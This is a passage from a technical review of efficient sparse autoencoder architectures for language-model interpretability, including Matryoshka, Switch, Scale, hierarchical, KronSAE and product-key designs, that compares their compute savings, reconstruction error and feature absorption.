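Each extra prefix repeats only the error calculation and the running total, which involve vectors of *d* numbers rather than matrices. For *d* = 2,304, the two extra prefixes add roughly 25,000 FLOPs per token to a dense step that takes 906 million. A program that decoded every prefix from scratch would process 43,008 decoder columns instead of 32,768, increasing the dense step's arithmetic by about 16%.

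### The measured overhead

Bussmann and colleagues report that training took about 50% longer with five prefixes (2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents). The extra arithmetic cannot explain this, because even decoding each prefix from scratch would add only about 41%, and their example code avoids this by keeping a running total. Memory traffic is a likelier cause. For instance, when a program slices the decoder matrix into five groups, PyTorch normally builds a gradient array the size of the whole matrix for each slice. If that is the reason, better code could remove much of the overhead, but the paper doesn't break down the training time.

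Reconstruction also suffers a little. The researchers trained on 500 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared the result with SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. At a width of 65,536 and an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed to identify a first letter | 1 | 3 |
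| Training time | about 1.5 | 1 |

The model's own predictions suffered less than the explained variance suggests. At larger L0, replacing the activations with either SAE's reconstructions did similar damage.

### Gains on probing and disentanglement

The other scores come from SAEBench, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues. In sparse probing with a single latent, Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 and all six alternatives at low L0. They also did considerably better on two disentanglement tests, which measure whether switching off the latents for one concept affects the classifier for that concept but not others. An automated judge rated their latents about as interpretable as those of BatchTopK SAEs.

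Matryoshka decoder directions also share less information than BatchTopK ones. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions. At the largest width they tested this way, it explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions.

These advantages grew with width. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all measures, while the other kinds often got worse. But on small models trained only on chess and Othello, where researchers know which features to look for, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than the others, and they did somewhat worse at an L0 above about 150.

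*SynthSAEBench* provides a check that doesn't depend on first letters. It trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, using five random seeds at each sparsity level. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, in their directions and in when they fired, despite poor explained variance. They did relatively worse at low L0, apparently because latents died, and the proposed remedy is a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix. The test may favour Matryoshka SAEs because the artificial features include explicit hierarchies, the structure that Matryoshka training is designed for.

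### Two ways to count the compute

Matryoshka training gives poor reconstruction for the FLOPs it uses. Explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72% means about 7% more error. According to the scaling formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, halving the width of a TopK SAE at *k* = 40 from 65,536 to 32,768 increases error by about the same amount. A BatchTopK SAE half as wide might therefore match the Matryoshka SAE's error in about a third of the training time. This is a rough estimate, because the formula describes another subject model and the two percentages are rounded.

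Matryoshka SAEs can still come out ahead when measured by usable features. The BatchTopK SAE's absorption rate of 0.49 means that another latent has taken over on about half of the tokens that a probe can classify by first letter. Using more compute on the BatchTopK SAE would probably not fix this. The absorbing code has a lower loss than the correct one, so longer training does not favor removing it, and a wider dictionary absorbs more. A narrower dictionary would absorb less, and one with 4,096 latents needs a sixteenth of the arithmetic, but it would lack most of the specific latents. The Matryoshka SAE's extra 50% training time is therefore easiest to justify when a researcher needs general and specific latents in the same dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs at equal width, not at equal training time, so they did not test this tradeoff directly.

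One run also yields several dictionary sizes, but the saving is modest. Training separate SAEs at the five widths above would take 1.81 times the arithmetic of training the widest alone, while the nested version takes about 1.5 times the training time, a saving of roughly a sixth. For widths of 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768, separate runs would take only 1.31 times the arithmetic of the widest alone, because the two smaller SAEs need so little. Nesting would then save compute only if its overhead with three prefixes were below 31%.

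The smaller dictionaries inside a Matryoshka SAE also don't quite match separately trained ones. Bussmann and colleagues compared the smaller dictionaries in a 36,864-latent Matryoshka SAE with separate BatchTopK SAEs of the same sizes and sparsities, and the separate SAEs explained more variance. In the Matryoshka SAE, 22 of the 32 active latents per token came from the first 2,304 latents, and only 10 came from the remaining 94% of the dictionary.

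A nested dictionary may save more after training. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, points out that a user can run only an inner dictionary if it is good enough for the task. Using 2,048 latents out of 32,768 cuts the encoder's arithmetic sixteenfold. BatchTopK's fixed inference threshold makes this simple, because whether a latent fires does not depend on the others.

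### Hedging and the choice of prefixes

The main objection is that small prefixes cause hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together, because reconstructing two features badly can give a lower error than reconstructing one of them well. In the lion example, suppose that a fifth of L-words are "Lion" and a single latent must represent them all. If its encoder and decoder share one direction, the best choice is about (0.97, 0.23) rather than (1, 0). In an experiment with the same proportions, the researchers found that the unwanted component was about a quarter the size of the correct one.

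On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below, the size range of the inner prefixes, and it had not disappeared at 65,536. Matryoshka training thus reduces absorption but increases hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to a general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues gave each prefix its own weight in the loss to balance the two. They trained SAEs with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, using ten seeds for each setting. Multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inwards, so that the smallest prefix counts about a third as much as the largest, gave the best results on sparse probing, splitting and one of the disentanglement tests. The other disentanglement test favoured heavier inner weights, and the researchers could not explain why. The weights are another setting to tune, and no single weight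 can cancel both effects when some specific features are much more common than others.

Bussmann and colleagues, in contrast, preferred equal weights. When they weighted each prefix in proportion to the number of latents it added, the damage to the model's predictions fell to about the level of BatchTopK, but absorption got worse. Their smallest prefix had 2,048 latents rather than 128, so it probably suffered less from hedging.

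The number of prefixes involves a similar trade-off. In runs of 200 million tokens with 65,536 latents, three prefixes preserved the model's predictions better than five but allowed more absorption. Ten prefixes reduced absorption slightly further but did much worse on predictions and interpretability. Drawing the prefix sizes at random for each batch gave similar or slightly worse scores than fixed sizes and could complicate training on several GPUs. There is still no standard number of prefixes; *Mind the Tail* (2026), a study of image data, uses ten for all its SAEs.

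Two later papers question whether the innermost latents are reliable. *HiPACE* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that a one-latent prefix learns the general feature, but the argument has to assume that this latent aligns with the feature, because the average activation also contains the specific features. *SAE++* (2026) argues, using a simplified linear model, that every larger prefix inherits the errors of the smaller ones it contains, and proposes a cascade of SAEs instead. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same features will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

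Google DeepMind nevertheless used a version of the Matryoshka loss for Gemma Scope 2, whose dictionaries range from about 16,000 to a million latents. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* cites reduced absorption as the reason. The suite combines the loss with JumpReLU, so nesting does not depend on BatchTopK. Kurochkin and colleagues combined nesting with a factorised encoder that needs less compute, without losing reconstruction quality.

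## Can routing each input to one small autoencoder cut the encoder's cost?

Sparse kernels leave one large computation, the encoder's forward pass, which scores every latent for every token. The Switch SAE (Mudide et al., ICLR 2025) reduces that computation by splitting the dictionary into *N* smaller autoencoders, called experts, and scoring the latents of only one expert per token. A small trained layer, the router, chooses the expert.

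The design comes from mixture-of-experts language models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. *Switch Transformers* (2021) sent each token to a single expert, which simplified the routing and reduced communication between chips. Earlier researchers had assumed that a router had to compare at least two experts on each token to learn.

### From the router to the reconstruction

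Each expert has *M*/*N* latents, with its own encoder and decoder. For an activation *x*, the Switch SAE works as follows:

1. The router subtracts a learned offset from *x* and multiplies the result by an *N* × *d* matrix. A softmax turns the *N* scores into probabilities that add up to one.
2. The expert with the highest probability takes the token, and the others do nothing.
3. That expert scores its own latents, keeps the *k* largest and decodes them, like a small TopK SAE.
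4. The program multiplies the expert's output by the expert's router probability and adds back the offset $b_{pre}$.

In symbols,

$$p(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{router}(x-b_{router})\big),\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i\,p_i(x),$$

$$\hat{x}=p_{i^*}(x)\;W^{dec}_{i^*}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{enc}_{i^*}(x-b_{pre})\big)+b_{pre}.$$

The weighting in step 4 trains the router. Choosing the highest probability passes no gradient back, but scaling the output by that probability does, because the probability then affects the reconstruction error. Gradient descent raises the probability if a larger output would lower the error. If a smaller output would, the probability falls and the other experts' probabilities rise. The chosen expert adapts to the scaling. With a probability of 0.8, for example, it has to produce a value of 5 to contribute 4.

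The loss adds a load-balancing term to the reconstruction error:

$$L=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\alpha\,N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of the batch that goes to expert *i*, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α is a coefficient that the researcher picks. Perfectly even routing makes the sum times *N* equal to 1, and sending every token to one expert with certainty makes it *N*. The fraction $f_i$ is a count and has no gradient, so training lowers this term by reducing the probabilities of experts that receive many tokens.

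Routing tokens evenly matters for speed, because hardware works best when every expert gets a similar number of them. *Switch Transformers* limits each expert to a fixed number of tokens, equal to an even share of the batch times a capacity factor, so an uneven router overflows some experts and leaves others idle. Mudide and colleagues found that the loss term for balancing the routing also lowered the reconstruction error.

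### Results on GPT-2 small

Mudide and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small for 100,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 820 million tokens. They compared the Switch SAE with TopK, Gated and ReLU SAEs.

In the comparison at matched FLOPs, each expert was as wide as a whole baseline SAE, so a Switch SAE with eight experts had eight times as many latents with nearly the same amount of computation. Switch SAEs with two, four and eight experts had lower error than all three baselines and preserved more of the model's prediction quality. They reached the TopK SAE's final error in under 20,000 steps, using a fifth of the training tokens. Across a range of sizes, they often matched the TopK SAE's error with about a tenth of the compute.

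Unlike reducing the compute per training step, needing fewer tokens also reduces the number of activations to harvest. But with eight experts, the weights, their gradients and Adam's running averages take eight times as much memory.

At matched width, the Switch SAE did worse than the TopK SAE at every number of experts, so it needs a wider dictionary, and more memory for its weights, to reach the same error. It also did worse on the outputs of MLP and attention layers than on the residual stream, so the main results probably show the method at its best. In an automated test, its latents were about as interpretable as those of TopK SAEs.

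### Counting the 128-fold saving

Mudide and colleagues claim that a Switch SAE can use up to 128 times fewer FLOPs per token than an ordinary SAE of the same width and still perform at least as well as a ReLU SAE. The figure comes from dividing the encoder among 128 experts and leaves out the router. That is a good approximation for very wide dictionaries, but the SAEs in this experiment had 24,576 latents, so the router computes 128 scores to choose an expert with only 192 latents.

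Their own formula counts six FLOPs per active parameter. The TopK SAE uses 2·*M*·*d* parameters, and the Switch SAE uses 2·*M*·*d*/*N* in the chosen expert and *N*·*d* in the router. The saving is therefore

$$\frac{2M}{2M/N+N}=\frac{49{,}152}{384+128}=96 .$$

At this width, the ratio peaks at about 111, with roughly 222 experts, so no number of experts would bring it to 128. Beyond that peak, the router grows faster than the experts shrink.

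Sparse kernels reduce a TopK step to (2*M* + 8*k*)·*d* FLOPs per token. A Switch SAE step needs 2·*M*·*d*/*N* FLOPs to score one expert's latents, 8·*k*·*d* for the sparse operations and 4·*N*·*d* for the router, whose forward pass and weight gradient both stay dense. The table gives the calculated savings for 24,576 latents and *k* = 32, and the baselines that each Switch SAE beat at equal width.

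| Experts | Latents per expert | Saving, all dense | Saving, sparse kernels on both sides | Baseline beaten at equal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,536 | 15.9× | 14.6× | Gated, on error and loss recovered |
| 32 | 768 | 31.3× | 25.7× | Gated, on loss recovered |
| 64 | 384 | 59.1× | 38.6× | ReLU, on error and loss recovered |
| 128 | 192 | 96× | 42.9× | ReLU, on loss recovered and mostly on error |

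With 128 experts, the saving falls from 96 times to about 43 times. Doubling the experts from 64 to 128 then saves only another 10% of the arithmetic, and it lowers quality. At the highest L0, the 128-expert SAE had higher error than the ReLU SAE, the weakest baseline. Nearly all of an expert's 192 latents are active at that L0, so TopK discards almost none of them.

The claim holds up much better at large widths. With about a million latents and 128 experts, the saving is 127-fold with dense arithmetic and 122-fold with sparse kernels.

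Adam updates every weight, whichever experts the batch used, so the optimiser also becomes significant when the rest of the step requires so little computation. By the same count that gave 0.02% for a dense SAE, Adam adds about 6% to the computation in the sparse 128-expert step at 24,576 latents and about 18% at a million.

Harvesting activations also limits the gain. Running nine layers of GPT-2 small takes about 127 million FLOPs per token, compared with 226 million for a dense TopK step at this width. If the activations are streamed for a single SAE, replacing TopK with the 128-expert Switch SAE cuts the total arithmetic 2.7-fold, or only 1.3-fold if the TopK SAE already uses sparse kernels.

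### Whether the saving shows up in elapsed time

The training code released with the method did not achieve these savings. In a forum discussion of the first write-up, a reader pointed out that the code appeared to compute every expert's latents for every token and then mask out the experts the router did not choose. It would therefore have used far more FLOPs than the published scaling curves suggested. The same reader expected the feature and FLOP-scaling results to hold for code that skips the other experts, since masking does not change the output.

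One of the authors replied and did not dispute this reading of the code. He had found that wider TopK SAEs took substantially longer to train on a single GPU, which he took as a sign that the encoder's forward pass was a major bottleneck. He was working on running the experts in parallel, which he hoped would shorten training. The reader who had examined the code thought that memory bandwidth might well be the main limit on speed, and expected comparing GPU time to be more informative than comparing FLOPs.

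An independent developer has since trained a Switch SAE with 24,576 latents, 32 experts and *k* = 32 on 300 million stored activations from GPT-2 small, using a cloud GPU with 16 GB of memory. Training took 26 minutes, excluding the time to generate the activations. On the same hardware, a TopK SAE of the same width processed about 17,500 tokens per second. The Switch SAE processed about 190,000, roughly ten times as many. At the TopK SAE's speed, the run would have taken nearly five hours.

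This is a third of the 31-fold saving that the formula gives for 32 experts, but it is a large gain for someone with a small GPU. Part of the shortfall comes from the data supply. The developer had to build a parallel downloader to feed the SAE, and his profiling suggested that the SAE could process at most about 280,000 tokens per second, 16 times the TopK rate. Small matrix products probably account for some of the rest. He judged the error similar to what Gao and colleagues had published, a less strict test than training both kinds of SAE on the same data.

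In the first runs, more than 30% of the latents were dead because the router rarely sent inputs to most of the experts. A balancing loss fixed this.

After routing, the chosen expert still scores all its latents densely. Kurochkin and colleagues put a factorised encoder inside each expert, and this version matched the ordinary Switch SAE in most configurations and beat it in some.

### Duplicated latents and separated features

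The experts share no latents, so when a property occurs in all kinds of text, every expert that receives it has to learn its own latent for it. One forum reader gave the example of a latent for the beginning-of-sequence token. This repetition explains why 5 to 10% of the decoder directions in a Switch SAE are near-duplicates.

A TopK SAE with 10% fewer latents has only about 1% more error at *k* = 32, according to the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4. If the same holds for GPT-2 small, losing 10% of the width to duplicates explains little of the gap to TopK at matched width.

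A more serious restriction is that all the active latents for a token must come from the same expert. Another reader gave the example of one latent for text inside parentheses and another for a model planning a coup. In an ordinary SAE, both can fire on the same token. In a Switch SAE, if they belong to different experts, only one can fire unless one expert learns a copy of the other's latent. A researcher therefore can't conclude from an inactive latent that its feature is absent, because the router may have chosen another expert. The author accepted the concern and described the Switch SAE as a proof of concept.

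### Several experts per token

*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this restriction by activating several experts at once, so latents from different experts can fire together. In its Scale SAE, the router picks the *e* most probable experts, all of them score their latents, and a single TopK selects the *k* largest scores across the whole group. The output is the sum of the experts' reconstructions, each weighted by its router probability.

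The second change, feature scaling, rewrites each expert's encoder matrix *W* as

$$\widehat{W}=\overline{W}+(1+\omega)\,(W-\overline{W}),$$

where $\overline{W}$ repeats the average encoder row and ω is a trained number. Training always made ω positive, which exaggerates the differences between latents. An unscaled encoder could learn exactly the same weights, so any benefit must come from the course that training takes.

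Xu and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2. They report 24% lower error and 99% less redundancy than earlier mixture-of-experts SAEs. Redundancy is the share of latents whose direction has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent's. With one active expert, the error was high and training was unstable. Using two or more experts fixed both problems, but using more than two gave little further improvement. With 16 active experts, the results worsened at low L0, but feature scaling lowered the error of this configuration by 10.9% on average.

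Scoring several experts multiplies the encoder's work unless the experts shrink. Xu and colleagues kept the number of scored latents at 768 by using 64 experts with two active, 128 with four, or 256 with eight. But the router grows with the number of experts. By the dense formula, the Scale SAE with 64 experts uses 4% more FLOPs than a 768-latent TopK SAE, and with 256 experts it uses 17% more. With sparse kernels on both sides and *k* = 32, the excess is 14% and 57%. The comparison that Xu and colleagues call strictly FLOP-matched is therefore not exactly matched.

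The dense baselines are a bigger problem because they have only 768 latents for activations with 768 dimensions, and few researchers would train an SAE that small. Against these, the Scale SAE had 37 to 43% lower error at an L0 of 32 to 128. Yet on a biomedical test set, its loss recovered was only comparable to the TopK SAE's, although it had 32 times as many latents. The comparison includes no dense SAE with 24,576 latents, so it is unclear how much of the gap at matched width the extra experts close.

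Xu and colleagues also found that the ordinary Switch SAE did not beat a TopK SAE at matched FLOPs, which contradicts Mudide and colleagues. They attribute this to redundancy, but redundancy at the 5 to 10% level that Mudide and colleagues measured would have too small an effect to explain the result. Xu and colleagues used 32 experts of 768 latents each, whereas the earlier matched-FLOPs runs on GPT-2 small used two to eight experts, so narrow experts may be the cause. The high error and instability of Xu and colleagues' single-expert runs also suggest a weak baseline.

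Some redundancy remained. When Xu and colleagues examined the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit, two latents in one expert stood for Apple the company. Another expert mixed plural nouns, plants and fruits, and one of the strongest latents had no single meaning.

### Small dictionaries under each latent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchical SAE that uses an ordinary TopK dictionary for routing. Each latent in this dictionary has a small sub-dictionary for special cases, which the SAE uses only when that latent is active. For example, one latent responds to marriage, and its sub-latents respond to divorce and engagement. Every token can use the general latents, so the sub-dictionaries do not need their own copies of them.

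Each sub-dictionary works in a small subspace of *s* dimensions and contributes one active sub-latent at most. For a forward pass, the main terms are

$$O(m_{top}\,d)+O(k\,s\,d)+O(k\,m_{low}\,s),$$

where $m_{top}$ is the number of top-level latents and $m_{low}$ the number of sub-latents under each. With 16,384 top-level latents, 16 sub-latents each, *s* = 4, *k* = 32 and *d* = 2,304, the sub-dictionaries add 262,144 latents but only about 1.6% to the encoder's arithmetic.

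Muchane and colleagues trained their SAE with four passes over a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. With 64 sub-latents under each latent, it reconstructed activations as well as a standard TopK SAE that used four times the compute. It also showed less absorption and used more similar latents for the same sentence in different languages.

Three things weaken the fourfold figure:

- The hierarchical SAE can use 32 top-level latents and 32 sub-latents on a token, while the standard SAE uses 32 in all, so the two did not have the same L0.
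- The weights take more room. With 64 sub-latents and *s* = 8, the projections into and out of the subspaces hold eight times as many weights as the top-level encoder and decoder. If a quarter of the compute means a quarter of the top-level width, the hierarchical SAE has about 2.3 times as many weights as the SAE it matches.
- The cost formula leaves out a penalty against overlapping top-level latents, which multiplies the whole encoder by the whole decoder at every step. Computed directly, it would add about a quarter to a dense training step at 16,384 top-level latents and the batch size of 32,512.

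Muchane and colleagues say they did no detailed compute analysis. The only timing they mention is that their SAE trained slightly faster than a TopK SAE with an auxiliary loss, and they attribute the difference to a naive implementation of that loss.

*Digging Deeper* (2026) builds on this design but lets each sub-encoder read the full activation instead of a small projection, and allows several active sub-latents per parent. With the same 16,384 top-level latents, 32 of them active, and 64 sub-latents per parent, the sub-encoders would add 12.5% to the encoder's arithmetic, compared with about 3% for the projected version.

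### Reusing a router that the language model already has

Many language models are now mixtures of experts, so they already have trained routers. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) uses such a router, frozen, to choose the dictionary. At block 15 of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the model sends each token to eight of 128 experts. The paper's NR-SAE gives each expert its own 512 latents and reconstructs each chosen expert's output with up to four of that expert's latents. It evaluates 4,096 of its 65,536 latents per token and adds no router parameters or balancing loss.

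Bistras and Johnson compared this with three controls that also had up to 32 active latents per token. Two controls assign dictionaries by the expert's rank in the router's ordering, from first to eighth choice, instead of by the expert's identity. The third shuffles the expert identities for every sequence.

| How the dictionary is chosen | Latents scored per token | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
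| Expert identity (NR-SAE) | 4,096 | 51.8% |
| Routing rank, wide dictionaries | 65,536 | 48.1% |
| Routing rank, narrow dictionaries | 4,096 | 45.8% |
| Shuffled identity | 4,096 | 38.7% |

NR-SAE thus had lower error than a control with the same number of weights while scoring a sixteenth as many latents. Part of this advantage comes from the language model's architecture, because each expert's output lies in a subspace of at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions, so knowing the expert narrows down where the output can be. The runs used only ten million tokens and 611 updates, and covered one layer. They did not compare NR-SAE with a learned router, and they measured error on separate expert outputs, not on their sum or on the language model's predictions.

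The sixteenfold cut in scoring did not make training faster. NR-SAE used 1.10 to 1.12 times as much chip time as the wide control, and a version that predicts each expert's output from the layer's input used up to 1.16 times as much. Bistras and Johnson did not complete a profile, but they suspect the extra time comes from sending tokens to their dictionaries, the many small matrix products and an optimiser that still updates every weight.

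## Can the encoder be built from fewer parameters?

The Switch SAE reduces the encoder's computation by limiting each token to one part of the dictionary. Other designs keep the whole dictionary available to every token and compute the scores from fewer encoder weights. The encoder holds only half of an SAE's weights, so these designs can't cut weight memory by more than half unless they also shrink the decoder.

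### KronSAE

KronSAE is the factorised encoder that Kurochkin and colleagues, at T-Tech, combined with the Matryoshka and Switch designs. It divides the dictionary into *h* groups called heads. Each head has *m* "base" rows and *n* "extension" rows, and every pairing of a base row with an extension row gives one latent. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the scores of the two rows, the latent's value is

$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{u_i v_j} & \text{if } u_i>0 \text{ and } v_j>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

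The latent fires only if both scores are positive, like a logical AND. The square root keeps the product from growing too large. TopK then selects the *k* largest latents across all heads.

The dictionary has *M* = *h*·*m*·*n* latents, but the encoder needs only *h*·(*m* + *n*) rows, or 1/*m* + 1/*n* of the usual number. For 16,384 latents with *m* = *n* = 4, there are 1,024 heads with eight rows each, or 8,192 rows. With 2,304-dimensional activations, the encoder's forward pass falls from 75.5 to 37.7 million FLOPs per token. The products and square roots add only about 33,000 FLOPs.

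The decoder still has all 16,384 columns, so the total weight count falls by only 25%, from 75.5 to 56.6 million. The arithmetic in a fully dense training step also falls by about 25%. With sparse kernels, the encoder's forward pass accounts for almost all the arithmetic, so the total falls by nearly half. The memory for latent values does not shrink, since TopK still chooses among 16,384 values per token.

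Sharing rows limits which latents can fire together, whereas an ordinary SAE can activate any set of latents. Suppose that in one head the positive base scores are 4 and 9, and the positive extension scores are 1 and 4. The four active latents have the values 2, 4, 3 and 6. They form two pairs whose members share no row, and both pairs have the same product (2 × 6 = 4 × 3 = 12). The products are equal for any positive scores, so if both latents in one pair are among the *k* largest, at least one latent in the other pair must be too.

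Kurochkin and colleagues see the grouping as an advantage, because many SAE features are correlated and a head can hold a correlated group. They tested this on artificial data with known blocks of correlated features, using dictionaries of 256 latents. On a measure of similarity between the learned and true correlations, where 1 is a perfect match, KronSAE scored between 0.17 and 0.30 across configurations, and TopK scored 0.12. In a KronSAE trained on language-model activations, latents also correlated more strongly with others in their own head than with the rest of the dictionary.

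### How much compute KronSAE saves at equal quality

Kurochkin and colleagues mostly compare KronSAE with TopK SAEs of the same width at equal FLOPs. The two explained about the same share of the variance on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B. KronSAE uses fewer FLOPs per token, so it can train on more tokens for the same total, nearly twice as many if *m* = *n* = 4. That total excludes the FLOPs for harvesting the extra activations. With 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a TopK SAE's encoder uses about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs on 500 million tokens. Harvesting activations for another 500 million tokens takes about 1.0 × 10¹⁸, nearly seven times as many.

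A separate set of runs avoids this problem by training both designs on the same number of tokens, with dictionaries of 32,768 latents. In these runs, KronSAE typically matched TopK's reconstruction at L0 values from 16 to 128, and sometimes slightly beat it, with fewer FLOPs.

A narrower TopK SAE can also save about as much arithmetic, with only slightly worse reconstruction. On Pythia-1.4B, halving the width from about 65,000 latents halved the arithmetic in both the encoder and the decoder, and lowered the best explained variance from 80.2% to 79.3%. KronSAE's advantage is therefore that it provides more latents for the same encoder arithmetic. In another test, a KronSAE with 65,536 latents (*m* = 4, *n* = 8) and one with 32,768 latents (*m* = 2, *n* = 4) both had 24,576 encoder rows. They explained 83.5% and 83.4% of the variance, so doubling the number of latents did not increase the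 encoder arithmetic or noticeably improve the reconstruction.

Kurochkin and colleagues also trained SAEs on three smaller Pythia models, with a budget of 125 million tokens. The table shows explained variance for TopK and for KronSAE with 512 heads and *m* = 8. The row counts follow from those settings.

| SAE | Latents | Encoder rows | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
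| TopK | 65,536 | 65,536 | 90.5% | 87.0% | 84.3% |
| KronSAE | 65,536 | 12,288 | 89.6% | 85.6% | 82.7% |
| TopK | 262,144 | 262,144 | 90.3% | 86.7% | 84.7% |
| KronSAE | 262,144 | 36,864 | 89.9% | 86.2% | 84.6% |

At the larger width, KronSAE uses a seventh of the encoder arithmetic and loses at most half a percentage point. But on two of the three models the wider TopK SAE did worse than the narrower one, so 125 million tokens were probably too few to train the wider one properly. Short runs favour designs with fewer parameters, and Kurochkin and colleagues expect KronSAE to fall behind TopK at large training budgets.

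The paper recommends keeping *m* small and using many heads, starting with *m* = 2, because this gives the best reconstruction. At *m* = 2 the encoder needs a fraction 1/2 + 1/*n* of the usual rows, so it always saves less than half of them. The settings *h*, *m* and *n* also need tuning. All the experiments for the paper, including preliminary ones, took about 330 GPU-days on H100s.

The paper plots the elapsed time of forward and backward passes at several activation sizes. KronSAE's time grows more slowly than the ordinary SAE's as the activations get larger, but the text gives no step times. Even if the time fell as much as the FLOPs, the saving on a whole project would depend on how much of the work is harvesting activations. For a single SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, trained with sparse kernels on streamed activations, halving the encoder would remove about 2% of the total arithmetic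 at 16,384 latents, 7% at 65,536 and 35% at a million. Kurochkin and colleagues acknowledge that, for larger models and dictionaries, running the subject model and the surrounding infrastructure may be the main bottleneck.

KronSAE's performance also depends on using TopK. At an L0 of 32, KronSAE explained 81.4% of the variance with TopK but 79.0% with JumpReLU, while an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 81.3%.

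### Absorption and interpretability in KronSAE

KronSAE showed less feature absorption than TopK at low L0. On Pythia-1.4B, KronSAE's absorption score was 0.244 at an L0 of 16, compared with 0.445 for TopK, and 0.129 at an L0 of 32, compared with 0.233. At an L0 of 128 and above, both scored below 0.01. On Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, KronSAE also had less absorption than TopK and about as much feature splitting. Matryoshka training reduced absorption much more in the comparison by Bussmann and colleagues, but the SAEs took longer to train.

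Kurochkin and colleagues offer two explanations. A specific latent fires only when its more general parent rows are active, which should make it harder for the specific latent to replace a general one. Separate heads should also keep a specific latent in one head from taking over a general latent in another. The researchers did not test either explanation separately, and the formula still allows a row in one head to learn to stay negative on inputs that a latent in another head represents.

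An automated judge rated KronSAE's latents more interpretable than TopK's, in a test on the first 3,072 latents of dictionaries with about 32,000. The individual rows were harder to interpret, because each contributes to several latents. One base row responded to the suffix "-like", to geographical directions and to spiritual concepts. Pairing it with an extension row for regional descriptions gave a latent for geographical regions, and pairing it with one for spiritual concepts gave a latent for abstract spiritual language. But a third pairing gave a latent for steroids and hormones, which neither row's description suggests. The AND rule therefore describes only some of the combinations that KronSAE learns.

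### Product-key memories

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used a more extreme factorisation called a product-key memory. Two small encoders each produce a list of scores. Each latent corresponds to a pair of scores, one from each list, and its value is their sum, or zero if the sum is negative. For 16,384 latents, each encoder needs 128 rows, so the two together have 256 rows instead of 16,384. The decoder still has a full column for every latent.

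The program can sometimes find the exact top *k* latents without computing every sum. It takes the *k* largest scores from each encoder, adds them in every combination, and keeps the *k* largest of the *k*² sums. This works because a latent that uses a score outside one encoder's top *k* has a smaller sum than at least *k* latents that share its other score. With *k* = 32, the program computes 1,024 sums per token, a sixteenth of the dictionary size.

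Adding the scores changes which latents fire. If the scores are 5 and −3, the latent has a value of 2, whereas KronSAE would leave it off. Combinations of latents are still restricted. Two latents that share no score have the same total value as the two latents formed by swapping their scores, as long as all four values are positive. So if the first two are among the *k* largest, at least one of the other two must be too. In KronSAE this applies only within a head (16 latents in the example above), but with a single pair of encoders it applies across the whole dictionary. EleutherAI acknowledges that the construction is less expressive because it cannot represent arbitrary combinations of latents.

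EleutherAI tested product-key encoders on skip transcoders, which are transcoders with an additional linear path from input to output. It trained the transcoders at three layers of SmolLM 2 135M, a small open language model, on about 0.3 billion tokens each. The product-key transcoders had 32 to 512 latents per activation dimension, and the ordinary TopK ones had 16 to 128.

The product-key transcoders trained faster than ordinary transcoders with the same number of latents, and some were still faster with up to four times as many. But they needed more latents to reach the same error, and at 512 latents per dimension they took longer to train than ordinary transcoders that had lower error. The training curves suggested that more tokens would not close the gap. In a few cases a product-key transcoder was both faster and more accurate, but not across all three layers, and EleutherAI was unsure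 whether the method was worth using.

Memory limits explain some of the slowdown at large sizes. On an A40 GPU, the researchers had to cut the batch from 32 sequences to 4 at 256 latents per dimension and to 2 at 512. The largest ordinary transcoder tested, with 128 latents per dimension, also needed a smaller batch, and EleutherAI expects larger ones would have slowed down more.

The sums are more likely to have filled the memory than the decoder's weights. SmolLM 2 135M has 576-dimensional activations, so the decoder with 512 latents per dimension has about 170 million weights, which take 0.7 GB at 32 bits. Training began with *k* at four times the activation size and lowered it over the first four-fifths of the run. When *k* is that large, the program has to form nearly every possible sum, about 295,000 per token. For a full batch of 65,568 tokens, these take 77 GB at 32 bits, more than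 the A40's 48 GB. The small encoders save little memory until *k* is small, so a run that starts with a small *k* might scale better.

Product-key latents were slightly more interpretable at every size. EleutherAI had a language model describe 200 random latents from each transcoder and then tested how well the descriptions predicted when the latents fired. Latents that share a score also had more similar descriptions than other latents, so the pairing produces groups of related latents.

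### Expander SAEs

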